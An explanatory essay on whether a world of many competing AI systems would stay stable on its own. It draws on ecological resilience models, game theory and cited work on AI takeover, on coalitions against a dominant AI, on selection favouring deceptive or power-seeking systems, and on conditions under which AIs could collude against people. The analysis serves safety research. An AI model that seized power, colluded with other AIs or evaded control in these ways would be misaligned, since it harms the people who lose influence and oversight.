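# Will a world of many AI systems settle into stability on its own, or does it need active control?

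## The question, and what stability means here

A multipolar world is one in which many artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the groups behind them, hold power and none can dominate the rest. Its opposite is a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify. Bostrom's definition also covers independent agents who all follow one self-enforcing moral code. In the narrower and more usual sense, a singleton is a single decision-maker, human or AI, with effective control over the whole world.

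The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that most older writing on advanced AI assumed a singleton and asked how to make that one system safe. The multipolar case has had less attention. Its usual definition, given by Raemon and Dakara in the AI Alignment Forum glossary entry *Multipolar Scenarios*, is that no single AI or agent takes over the world, which is broad enough to cover very different worlds. The 2026 essay distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can model directly, from a "fully diluted" world of almost countless AIs, which the tools of economics and evolutionary theory fit better.

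One claim is that a world of many AI systems would stay stable without active control, because a rough balance of power corrects its own disturbances. If one AI tries to seize control, many others of similar strength stand to lose, so they resist and stop it. A faulty AI does limited harm because others contain it and better ones soon replace it. This works even if no designer foresaw the disturbance. The claim appeals to people who fear centralised power, whose dangers, according to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, include single points of failure and a ruthless contest for the top position.

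The rival claim is that nothing in a multipolar world pushes it toward a state people would want, and several forces push it away. AIs that devote no resources to human welfare can outgrow AIs that devote some. Even random drift in the values of many learning systems would carry most of them away from human aims, because almost any change in values would be a change away from those aims. On this view, someone has to design any balance worth having, and it lasts only as long as someone maintains it.

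These claims do not quite contradict each other. A balance of power among AIs could hold for centuries while the people living under it lost everything they cared about. Whether that counts as stability depends on the definition.

### Three meanings of "stable"

"Stable" sometimes means that things have stopped changing, as when prices settle, a convention takes hold, or each party's share of power stays the same. The technical word for this is equilibrium, a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. At other times "stable" means that a system survives shocks, even if it changes a lot between them. In debates about AI, it often means that people keep their safety and their influence over what happens. This last sense is a judgement about outcomes, and a system can stop changing without meeting it.

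The first two do not always occur together in nature. The ecologist C. S. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, described the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. Since the early 1700s the budworm had broken out six times, and between outbreaks it was extremely rare. Each outbreak killed much of the mature balsam fir. That made room for spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise have crowded out, and young fir then grew back. The insect's numbers swing enormously, yet the community of insect, predators and trees persists, and Holling argued that it persists because of the swings. An economy of AI traders might likewise last through large, frequent price changes. A fixed division of power among AIs might look calm for decades and still collapse at the first unexpected event.

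A system can also survive shocks without serving people. The ecologists Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, noted that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. They argued that any claim of resilience should specify what is resilient and to which disturbance.

A simulation in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) shows the same pattern in a society that includes AI. With moderate governance, the simulated society recovered from shocks within 4.0 to 7.4 units of time and kept a coexistence index near 0.991. With no governance, it also recovered quickly, but to a state of poor coexistence and heavy conflict. Under heavy governance, a shock to the governing arrangements themselves took 85 units of time to wear off. These numbers depend on the simulation's equations and settings and are not forecasts. They do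 show that a society can recover quickly to a bad state, so evidence of quick recovery cannot by itself settle whether active control is needed.

Many adaptive parties can settle into a bad outcome even if none of them intends harm. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine competing AI booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables even though every system has done its job. Trivedi and colleagues argue that most coordination problems have several self-sustaining outcomes, which can differ sharply in how well people fare, and that settling into a bad one is a greater danger than failing to settle.

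Stability also does not count in favour of one form of world order over another, because a stable order need not be good. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable for ever but might also be bad. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, about a May 2026 workshop on life after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), asked which "good stable states" humanity might hope to reach. An organiser's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* said there was "still basically no plan or positive vision".

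### A lake with two stable states

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from one small model. The ecologists Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, offered an equation for a lake that can be either clear or murky:

dx/dt = a − bx + r x^p / (x^p + h^p)

Here x is the amount of nutrient suspended in algae, which makes the water murky, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Nutrients flow in from the land at rate a, and the lake loses them at rate b per unit present. The last term is recycling, in which murky water releases nutrients from the lake bed at a maximum rate r. Recycling is close to zero when x is well below the level h and close to its maximum when x is well above it. The exponent p sets how abruptly recycling increases between the two.

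With b = r = h = 1 and p = 8, the lake is in equilibrium (dx/dt = 0) when a = x − x^8/(x^8 + 1). If the inflow a is 0.5, the lake has equilibria at x = 0.504, where the recycling term x^8/(x^8 + 1) is 0.004, at x = 1, where it is 0.5, and at x = 1.452, where it is 0.952. In each case, x minus the recycling term equals the inflow of 0.5.

The middle equilibrium, x = 1, is a boundary. If the lake starts at x = 0.9, dx/dt is about −0.10, so the water clears until x falls to 0.504. If it starts at 1.1, dx/dt is about +0.08, so x rises to 1.452. The set of starting states from which a system ends up in a given state is called that state's basin of attraction. Here, every value below 1 is in the basin of the clear state, and every value above 1 is in the basin of the murky state. Within either basin the lake is self-stabilising, meaning that it returns to where it was after a disturbance without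 outside correction.

If the inflow a rises slowly, as it might when farms upstream use more fertiliser, the clear state gets slightly less clear and the boundary moves down towards it. At a = 0.660 the two merge, at x of about 0.77, and vanish. If a rises any further, the lake moves to a murky state near x = 1.64. This value of a is a tipping point, a value of a condition at which a small further change sends the system to a different state. The large and lasting change that follows is called a regime shift.

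Bringing the inflow, a, back to 0.65 does not clear the lake, because the murky state still exists at that level and the lake is already in it. The murky state disappears only when the inflow falls below 0.389, about 41 per cent below the level at which the lake turned murky. This is called hysteresis, which means that undoing a shift requires taking conditions back well past the point where it occurred. Between 0.389 and 0.660, the lake can be in either state, depending on its history.

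| Inflow a | Clear state | Boundary | Murky state | Distance from clear state to boundary | Rate of return to clear state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | none | none | no limit | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | none | none | 1.68 | none | none |

Not every lake behaves this way. Scheffer and colleagues point out that two stable states are possible only if recycling, at its steepest, rises faster with x than losses do. With p = 8, the steepest slope is about 2.0, compared with a slope of 1 for losses. With p = 2, it is about 0.65, so the lake has a single equilibrium at every inflow and recovers from any shock. The same equation can therefore describe a lake that always recovers or one that can flip permanently, depending on the strength of the self-reinforcing feedback.

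### Speed of return and size of basin

Holling's 1973 paper separated two properties that ecologists had treated as one. It defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, so a system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. It defined resilience as persistence, the capacity to absorb change without turning into something else. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling named these two properties engineering resilience and ecological resilience. On its own, "resilience" now commonly has the second meaning, the size of disturbance a system can absorb and still stay in its basin. Carpenter and colleagues measured it in a lake model as the distance from the clear state to the boundary of its basin.

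The last two columns of the table show the two measures. The rate of return is the fraction of a very small disturbance that would disappear per unit of time if it kept shrinking at its initial pace. Between a = 0.50 and a = 0.62, the distance to the boundary shrinks by more than half, while the rate of return falls by a third. Both fall here, but one can change without the other. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by ten makes the lake recover ten times as fast but leaves every equilibrium and boundary where it was. A population of AI systems that reacts in milliseconds could likewise recover very quickly from small disturbances and still have hardly any resilience.

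Loss of resilience is also hard to see. As the inflow rises from 0.50 to 0.62, the clear state moves only from 0.50 to 0.65. Someone who samples the water finds a slightly greener lake and no sign that a shock less than half as large as before would now turn it murky. Scheffer and colleagues stress that a system may change little before it shifts, and that warning signals are difficult to obtain. At a = 0.62 the clear state is also metastable, meaning it lasts even though the lake would not settle there from a neutral start. A lake that starts midway, at x = 1, ends up murky.

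Nobody has fitted the lake equation to a world of AIs, but models that include AI can have the same structure. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how human skill and reliance on AI influence each other over time. The system settles into one of two end states: skilled people who do not delegate, or unskilled people who delegate everything. The second has no counterpart in versions of the model without AI or with a fixed amount of delegation. As the AI improves, more starting points lead to the unskilled state. AI quality plays the role that fertiliser plays in the lake, which is uncomfortable because most people want better AI.

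The lake example leaves out features that matter later in this report. It has one variable and one outside pressure. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that real systems have many of both, so a tipping "point" is really a line or surface of critical combinations, which chance events blur further. The lake example also has no strategic adversary, while a world of capable AIs would probably contain several. When Sobkowicz (2026) applied models from ecology and mechanical engineering to public trust in science in *Below the Surface*, he had to add an adversary who chooses where to apply the pressure, because the original models didn't include one.

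### Standing rules and active steering

"Control" also has two meanings here, standing rules and active steering. A standing rule is a constraint built into the parts or their surroundings in advance, which then works without an operator. For example, a permanent cap on fertiliser keeps the value of a low, and the lake needs no further management. In active steering, a party keeps watching the system and intervenes to correct it, like a warden who samples the water every week and removes nutrients whenever x comes near the boundary. Standing rules fail when conditions arise that their makers did not foresee, while active steering fails when the warden is slow, mistaken, bribed or gone.

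How much steering a lake needs depends on whether the state people want is an equilibrium. At a = 0.50, a murky lake needs only one push. Once x is brought below 1, by any means, the lake clears by itself and stays clear. Ecologists have managed this in real lakes by removing fish. At a = 0.70, the same push has no lasting effect, because no clear equilibrium exists. The warden could still hold x at 0.65, but only by removing about 0.08 units of nutrient per unit of time, indefinitely. Much of the disagreement about multipolar AI can be put in these terms. If a world that is good for people is an equilibrium with a wide basin, it needs little help. If its basin is narrow, rules that widen it may be enough, perhaps with an occasional push. If it is not an equilibrium, someone has to hold it in place forever or change the conditions until it becomes one.

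Holding a system in one state indefinitely can work. Holling's example in 1996 was body temperature. Birds and mammals keep theirs within a narrow band, close to the level that would kill them, and have flourished. However, they use about ten times as much metabolic energy as cold-blooded animals. By Holling's figures, land animals that regulate their temperature can also survive a range of internal temperatures of only about 20 degrees Celsius, compared with about 40 for those that do not. He offered this as a metaphor. It fairly illustrates the burdens that steering can impose, but it can't be used to estimate how large they would be for AIs.

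Proposals for AI usually mix the two forms of control. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) recommends standing rules that impose delays and several stages of approval on AI decisions with large or irreversible effects. It also recommends early-warning indicators for lost resilience, which are useful only if someone is watching them and can act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing AI agents (AI systems that act on their own). The principles range from limits on what an agent may access, which developers set at the design stage, to human oversight while the agent runs. The contributors concede that practices for systems of many agents are still being researched.

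A borderline case that recurs in this report is AIs restraining other AIs. The system is stabilising itself if they restrain a rogue because its success would hurt them. It is under active control if a regulator assigns them to police the others, even when no human takes part in the policing.

The question in the title has at least four possible answers. A multipolar world might stabilise on its own, only under standing rules, or only with continuing steering, or it might remain unstable even with steering. The first three answers leave open whether people would choose the resulting state.

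### What each kind of evidence can show

Argument can identify the forces at work and the conditions under which each would dominate, but it is a poor way to estimate their strength. A writer can show that competition erodes good behaviour and containment protects it without showing which effect is stronger. Mathematics can establish exactly what follows from given assumptions, such as how many interacting parts a system can have before small disturbances start to grow, but whether real AIs meet those assumptions is a separate factual question.

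Ecosystem records cover real systems with many parts over decades, including collapses, recoveries, and some cases where people managed one place and left a similar one alone. They are a limited guide to AI because fish and grasses can't study a manager's plans, as AI systems could. Experiments on groups of AI agents test AI directly, and an experimenter can change one condition at a time and see how the group's behaviour changes. But most of the groups are small, the runs are short, and little is at stake.

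Automated markets and networks have dealt with real money, adversaries and accidents for years. But almost all of them operate under human rules, with human operators close by. Their record is therefore much better evidence of how such systems fail and how people rescue them than of what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.

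## The arguments on each side

Hardly anyone who favours a multipolar world thinks it would balance itself under all conditions. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2023), in *Can Dumb Apes Plan for Future AI*, wants AIs to compete with each other, but he agreed "at all levels" with the remark that competitive games need rules and referees. The several arguments for self-stabilisation each depend on certain conditions, and most of the dispute is about whether those conditions would hold.

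### Rivals against an aggressor

The claim that rivals would stop an AI that tried to dominate assumes that they would lose out if it succeeded, would notice the attempt in time, and would together be stronger than it. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the researcher Beren Millidge reasons from strategy games such as Civilization. A person playing against the computer tends to get further and further ahead, because more land brings more people, science and soldiers, which bring more land. Human opponents notice this early and join forces against the leader, and after enough diplomacy the players usually form two blocs of nearly equal strength. Millidge expects AIs that emerge at about the same time to behave similarly, and thinks the resulting balance could last indefinitely.

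Suppose the leader holds a share s of all power, and one unit of attacking strength overcomes k units of defending strength. The leader can beat everyone else combined if ks > 1 − s, or s > 1/(1 + k). When attack and defence are equally strong (k = 1), the leader needs more than half of all power. When k = 3, it needs more than a quarter. If half of the rivals' strength stays out of the coalition against the leader, the threshold at k = 1 drops from a half to a third.

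Much depends on how equal the parties are and who counts as one party. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of linked AI chips) in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. If the United States acted as one party, no coalition could match it. That share is a much smaller threat to the balance if it is divided among companies that distrust each other. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin calls for AIs that are independent, roughly equal and rewarded for holding each other accountable, but he admits that this would be difficult to set up.

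The coalition also has to act in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the timing in a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their simplest model, a second AI starts its rise some time after the first, a delay they call the lag. The first AI needs a certain time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival, and the second needs a certain time to prepare its defence. The first AI wins, and the world becomes unipolar, if

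attack time < lag + defence time.

Defence has to be faster than attack by the whole length of the lag. In one example, someone expects the lag to last months and the preparations to take days, and the model then gives a probability of 92 per cent or more for a unipolar outcome.

The result can be very sensitive to the lag. Suppose that attacks take 30 days to prepare on average and defences take 12, and that attack time, defence time and lag are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 3 days. The inequality then gives a 6 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome if the average lag is 10 days, 28 per cent if it is 15 and 65 per cent if it is 20. But the model has only two AIs, one round of action and no bargaining, so it leaves out the coalitions that Beren's argument relies on.

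A lead also matters more if AI capability compounds quickly. If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes an AI 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the AI about 8,000 times as capable. Beren leans weakly towards slower growth, though he calls confident predictions on this subject foolhardy. When he wrote in January 2026, training a successor model seemed to take three to six months, extra resources brought diminishing returns, and new chips and power supplies took months or years to arrive. Training time could shorten as AI takes over more of the research.

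Beren suggests that evenly matched AIs could end their stalemate by agreeing to divide the universe in proportion to their power. People might get very little under such a deal, because they would have hardly any power of their own.

### Deterrence between states

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the argument to governments in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a state saw a rival nearing dominance through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. Every state can foresee this, so none tries to gain dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

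However, their balance needs standing rules and ongoing monitoring. They want states to make clear which acts would bring which response, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that the same threat is dangerous, because nuclear-armed rivals may strike first if a takeover by one project merely looks credible. Whether the threat prevents a war or starts one depends largely on what each side can see. Progress in a training run is harder to see than a missile launch because it is gradual and happens inside a building. Better information could help, because parties race hardest when they are unsure who will win, according to AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (Katja Grace and others, 2024). But it could also make war more likely, since a government has the most reason to attack when it is certain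 that it is losing.

Beren concludes that anyone who fears a singleton has a reason to race even without hope of winning, because a close second leaves the winner less time to seize control. But a close race also pushes everyone to cut corners on safety, so keeping power balanced can make each system less safe.

### Trade, specialisation and law

A second argument for self-stabilisation is that each AI does better by dealing fairly with the others than by fighting them, provided that no AI is best at everything, they can trade, and they will meet again.

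In support, Beren (2026) gives the example of plankton in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. Plankton species compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no species has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so being stronger in one respect makes it weaker in another. Other species also gain by specialising against a species that becomes very common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Beren compares it to a coalition against a leader.

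His case for cooperation depends on roughly equal power, gains from trade, ways to stop cheating, memory of past dealings, and good communication. A standard result in game theory shows why repeated dealings matter. Suppose two AIs each get 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Once one AI cheats, the other never cooperates again, and each values a gain in the next round at d times the same gain now. Lasting cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − d), and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation is at least as good whenever d is 0.5 or more.

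That result assumes the victim survives to retaliate. At d = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30. If one AI can destroy the other and take assets worth more than 30, losing future trade no longer deters it. The argument from trade therefore depends on the same balance between attack and defence as the argument about coalitions.

Abundance might weaken the motive to attack. In an essay in *AI Prospects*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that greatly expanded resources can reduce greed and conflict, even when one party's larger share means a smaller share for another. If a party's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its wealth, going from 1 unit to 50 adds 3.9 to its satisfaction, and going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.7, so it would be foolish to risk the first gain for the second. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values the second fifty units as much as the first. Beren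 raises a similar worry, that AIs with single, fixed goals would have less to trade than people, who want many different things at different times.

Beren wants free communication and repeated dealings so that AIs will cooperate, but Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists both among the conditions that help AIs collude against people. The list, which first appeared in his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), also includes small numbers of AIs, similar histories and goals, and plots that can succeed even if some AIs refuse to join. To make collusion harder, Drexler recommends many diverse systems, narrow channels between them, critics whose task is to find each other's faults, and fixed models that handle each problem without memory of the last.

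The usual objection is that AIs much cleverer than their designers would see that they all gain by cooperating. They could predict each other's behaviour and work with those that would cooperate in return. Drexler replies that the question-answering systems he has in mind would make one-off decisions with little knowledge of their wider situation, and that one defector could ruin the plot. His reply is plausible for a carefully designed system. It is less reassuring for a free market of AI agents with long memories and open communication channels, because agents that could unite against a rogue AI could unite against people in the same way.

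In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson thinks that law can protect people even if AIs don't share their values. He compares this to choosing a country to retire to, where low prices and safety from theft matter more than the residents' opinions. If AIs keep peace among themselves under the same law that protects human property, people could live comfortably off their savings. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that people and AIs should live intermingled so that natural alliances include both. The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. It argues that many small trades would then give both sides a reason for peace, while a right not to suffer needless harm would have little effect alone.

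A commenter on Hanson's post objected that fair markets have appeared only where someone stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law must include a way to prevent centralised power. Another objection is that slave-owning societies enforced contracts between owners but denied the enslaved any protection. AIs could likewise keep a reliable law among themselves that doesn't protect humans, unless they would lose something by excluding them.

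### Many chances to correct mistakes

A singleton's aims must be aligned with human interests on the first attempt, because nobody could correct them afterwards. In a multipolar world, people could learn from a faulty AI and build the next one better. Beren observes that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, without seeing it or its predecessors. A few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that worked fairly well.

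Variety among AI systems could also help. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents instead of a single superintelligent one. On safety, *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that one organisation would typically spend less on rigorous attempts to break its own systems than an ecosystem of rivals would, and would be easier for a deceptive AI to fool.

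Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. A unipolar world would then have a 90 per cent chance of failure, because it depends on one AI. In a large multipolar population, about a tenth of the AIs would be aligned, and people might exert influence through coalitions, as small states do. They tentatively judge the multipolar world safer, but accept that a high enough risk of long wars between AIs, in which people could die as bystanders, could reverse their verdict.

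The comparison holds only if the AIs fail independently. If each of twenty AIs has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that none is aligned is then 0.9 to the twentieth power, or 12 per cent. If all twenty are copies of one model, the chance is still 90 per cent. Correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choice at once because they share a model, data or instructions, can therefore make an apparently multipolar world as risky as a world with one AI.

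For mistakes to be corrected, people must also survive and notice them, and the replacement AI must be better for people. Newer AIs may well replace a faulty one, as Beren expects, but customers and owners choose an AI for what it does for them. The AI that spreads may therefore be one that earns more for its owner while harming outsiders.

### Containing a rogue

If defence is about as strong as attack and enough AIs are well behaved, those AIs can contain and shut down a rogue one. Beren compares rogue AIs to criminals and sociopaths, who make up a noticeable part of the population but don't destroy mostly cooperative societies. He says they do not dominate "when properly controlled". Police, courts and prisons provide much of that control, so the comparison supports standing rules and active steering at least as well as it supports self-stabilisation.

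Stability also depends on how much damage one criminal can do. If an attack has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A society can recover from a successful fraud but might not recover from an engineered plague, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the spread of such weapons first among the dangers of a multipolar world. Defenders have advantages too. Beren notes that an attacker probably has to prepare a biological weapon in secret, while defenders can work openly and would have AI of nearly the same quality. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity, but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at cyberattack.

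People can change the balance between attack and defence. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, a small operating-system core with mathematically proved security properties. It gives each part of a computer system access only to what that part needs, so an intruder who breaks into one part gains little else. Drexler holds that stable safety requires stable defence, and would use AI to plan that defence before attackers have comparable tools. Both proposals improve the odds of containment, but someone has to build the defences first.

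Containing a rogue AI depends partly on what share of other AIs are well-behaved. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a well-behaved tenth of the population might give people a voice in a coalition. That tenth would not be enough to police the rest, unless many AIs with no regard for people also had selfish reasons to stop a rogue.

### Selection against systems that serve people

On the opposing side, the worry is that AIs that devote no resources to people will outgrow the others. This depends on three premises: AIs differ in how many resources they devote to human interests, they pass these differences on to their successors, and those that devote less grow faster.

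Bostrom (2004) argued for active control in *The Future of Human Evolution*, before the argument clearly applied to any existing AI. Humour, love, play and art take time and resources, so agents that did without them might outcompete agents that cared about them. This could leave a rich, technically advanced civilisation in which nobody enjoyed anything. He thought only a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could control such an evolution. Hendrycks (2023) applied the reasoning to AI developers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Competing companies and armies will choose the systems that win, and he expects these to include deceptive and power-seeking ones. He proposed combining carefully designed goals, limits on what AIs can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

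How fast this would happen depends on how much of their income AIs divert to human interests. Suppose AIs compete for a fixed stock of resources, 99 per cent of which starts with AIs that divert a fraction c of their income in this way. The rest starts with AIs that divert nothing, and every AI's successors inherit in proportion to what it reinvests. Each generation, the ratio of the first group's resources to the second's is multiplied by 1 − c. If c is 10 per cent, the second group catches up after 44 generations, which is less than a year if there is a new generation every week. If c is 1 per cent, it takes 457 generations, or nearly nine years.

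The same calculation shows how to avoid the result. If people reward AIs that serve them, or a law penalises those that don't, c can fall to zero or below, and selection then works in people's favour. So the argument doesn't establish which way selection pushes until someone shows that serving people puts an AI at a net disadvantage.

Beren doubts that competition destroys values. He argues that human kindness came from competition, because groups whose members helped each other beat groups whose members did not. In his account, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist large gaps in power. AIs under the same kind of pressure might develop something similar. But those feelings evolved among people who were roughly equal and needed each other, and Hendrycks argues that AIs would have little reason to reciprocate with humans who had little to offer. Beren adds that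 AIs might also break the pattern by reading each other's minds, merging instead of trading, or calculating the best moment to betray a partner, whereas people rely on a rule against betrayal.

A bolder claim is that all complex systems tend towards cooperation. The personal essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* treats cancer as the model of defection, a rare failure of cells that normally work together. The comparison is a poor fit for the idea that systems stabilise themselves without rules, because the body repairs damaged DNA and sends immune cells to destroy tumours, and cancer still kills millions of people a year. The essay does offer a useful test of its claim, which should be reconsidered if experiments show that more intelligent artificial systems defect more when they act in groups.

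Selection and random drift, which pessimists often mention together, threaten AIs' concern for people in different circumstances. Selection removes the concern if it puts an AI at a disadvantage. If the concern has no effect on an AI's success, selection doesn't act on it, but it can still be lost through drift. Only concern that gives an AI an advantage would persist without someone's effort to maintain it.

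### Harm that no agent chose

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how people could lose control without any AI rebelling. In its scenario, companies replace their managers with AI because it is quicker and cheaper. Automated companies deal most easily with each other, and companies that keep human managers lose business. The automated companies eventually form a "production web" that makes goods mostly for its own members. People can no longer tell whether the web serves them, and by the time it has used up the farmland, water and air they need, they can't stop it.

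Reforming any one company would not help, because another would take its business. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of which agents carry it out. He was arguing against the hope that a multipolar world would be safe if each AI faithfully obeyed its owner, since the outcome would be the same even if every company in the story had an obedient AI.

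Grace and her co-authors at AI Impacts give smaller examples. If AI lets customers compare prices perfectly, an employer that treats its workers a little better than it has to may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If AI finds pesticides whose damage is hard to trace, competition may force every producer to use them. But they know of no case in which such pressures caused harm on a scale that threatened humanity, and they add that AI might relieve these pressures as easily as worsen them.

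*Multipolar AI is Underrated* explains how AI might help groups escape bad outcomes. Groups get stuck in them partly because partners are hard to find, bargaining takes time and enforcement is expensive. Personal AI assistants could make all three easier. Programs that can read each other's code could check in advance whether a promise would be kept, so thousands of parties might agree to stop polluting on condition that all the others stop too. This is a good answer to traps that everyone involved wants to escape, but in Critch's story, the companies have less and less reason to include people in the bargain.

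### Losing influence while markets work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with being needed. This can happen even if supply matches demand in every market and each step looks sensible to those who take it. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to defend influence in others. For example, voters with less money have less say over the laws that govern wealth.

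Hanson would reply that people who can't sell their labour can live on their investments, and that with high returns even modest savings could support many descendants. But his example of horses shows what can happen without property. When cars arrived, people who preferred to work with horses could expect lower wages, while the horses "did far worse", since most could not afford subsistence. Unlike horses, people can own property, but they keep it only while courts and governments enforce their claims, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to need people less as well.

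People might still matter as allies. Brin suggests that evenly matched AIs would seek human support because it could decide which of them wins. If two blocs each hold 49 per cent of power and people hold 2 per cent, people decide the winner, but if the blocs hold 60 and 38 per cent, human support doesn't change the outcome. Brin himself says the idea "sounds iffy". People have this leverage only while the AIs are closely matched and human resources still count for something.

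### Are the systems we see a fair sample?

Much of the confidence that many AI systems will stabilise on their own comes from examples. Brin (2026), in *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities*, calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests. In forests, markets and the international order, many self-interested parties also seem to be in some sort of balance.

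According to the survivorship argument, these examples mislead us because the only systems we can look at today are those that have lasted. Systems that destroyed themselves are gone, and so are the losers within the systems that survived, such as most start-up companies, many of Lake Victoria's fish species and most of Guam's forest birds. Someone who examines what is left will find balance almost everywhere and conclude that systems with many agents naturally reach it.

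The distortion can be large. Suppose new systems appear at a steady rate, and that one in ten lasts a thousand years while the other nine last ten years each. At any moment, about 92 per cent of existing systems will be long-lived, even though nine out of ten new ones fail within a decade. If only one in a hundred new systems is long-lived, long-lived systems still make up about half of those in existence. A world of powerful AIs would be a new system, so the relevant survival rate is that of new systems.

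This is a strong objection to a careless inference, but it doesn't show that a multipolar world would collapse. If 99 per cent of new systems were durable, an observer would also see balance almost everywhere. The argument removes a reason for optimism but includes no estimate of how often new systems fail.

Some systems have been observed from the beginning, so their records include the failures. Biologists have watched species arrive on new islands, exchanges have records of markets from their first day of trading, and experimenters can start a hundred groups of AI agents and count how many fall apart. An old system can also provide fair evidence if observers choose it before a shock and report what happens whether or not it recovers. Selection can instead overrepresent failures, because a market crash attracts more study than a quiet year.

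Survivorship bias also affects the evidence for control. The central banks, safety agencies and constitutions that people cite as proof that control works are the ones that survived, while many regulators and empires failed and disappeared. Anyone who discounts old forests as evidence for self-stabilisation for this reason should discount these institutions too.

If unstable arrangements keep breaking down and being replaced, the world will eventually reach one that lasts. This stability would arise without anyone designing it, but people could be among the parties that disappeared before then.

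### The costs of control

Those who distrust control reply that a party strong enough to keep every AI in order is also strong enough to rule. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that such a party could fix its own values permanently and become sluggish, as the essay says research ethics boards have. It also describes the historical record of unipolar government as one of totalitarian rule and genocide, though the survivorship objection also applies to surviving examples of divided government.

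Control can also push dangerous research into secrecy. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his 2026 book published by Metro Silicon Valley, Brin grants that a research pause has worked once, in 1975, when biologists suspended work on recombinant DNA for some months while they agreed on safety rules. The laboratories were few and knew each other, and their governments supported the pause. Brin thinks none of this is true of AI, and that a forced pause would send talented researchers to secret laboratories.

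The risk that control fails everywhere at once has to be compared with the risk of dividing control. Suppose one world controller has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and that its failure is a disaster for everyone. Ten regional controllers with the same failure rate, failing independently, would almost never all fail in the same year, but the chance that at least one of them fails is 9.6 per cent. Ten controllers are therefore much safer than one if a regional failure stays regional, but nearly ten times as dangerous if it spreads to the other regions. Which arrangement is safer depends on coupling, which is how strongly a change in one part of a system affects the others.

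Limits on access, shared courts, liability for harm and market rules for AI agents are forms of control that leave power divided. They avoid some of the danger of a single world ruler, but they bring back the problem of who enforces the rules when the strongest parties want them gone.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides differ on the following premises, which evidence can test.

- Power is spread widely enough that no party can beat the others combined, and leads shrink over time. Leads that keep growing would count against self-stabilisation.
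- Defence is nearly as strong as attack, including against attacks that need to succeed only once. The record of automated networks under attack bears on this.
- AIs fail independently. If systems from different developers make the same mistakes at the same time, large numbers offer little protection.
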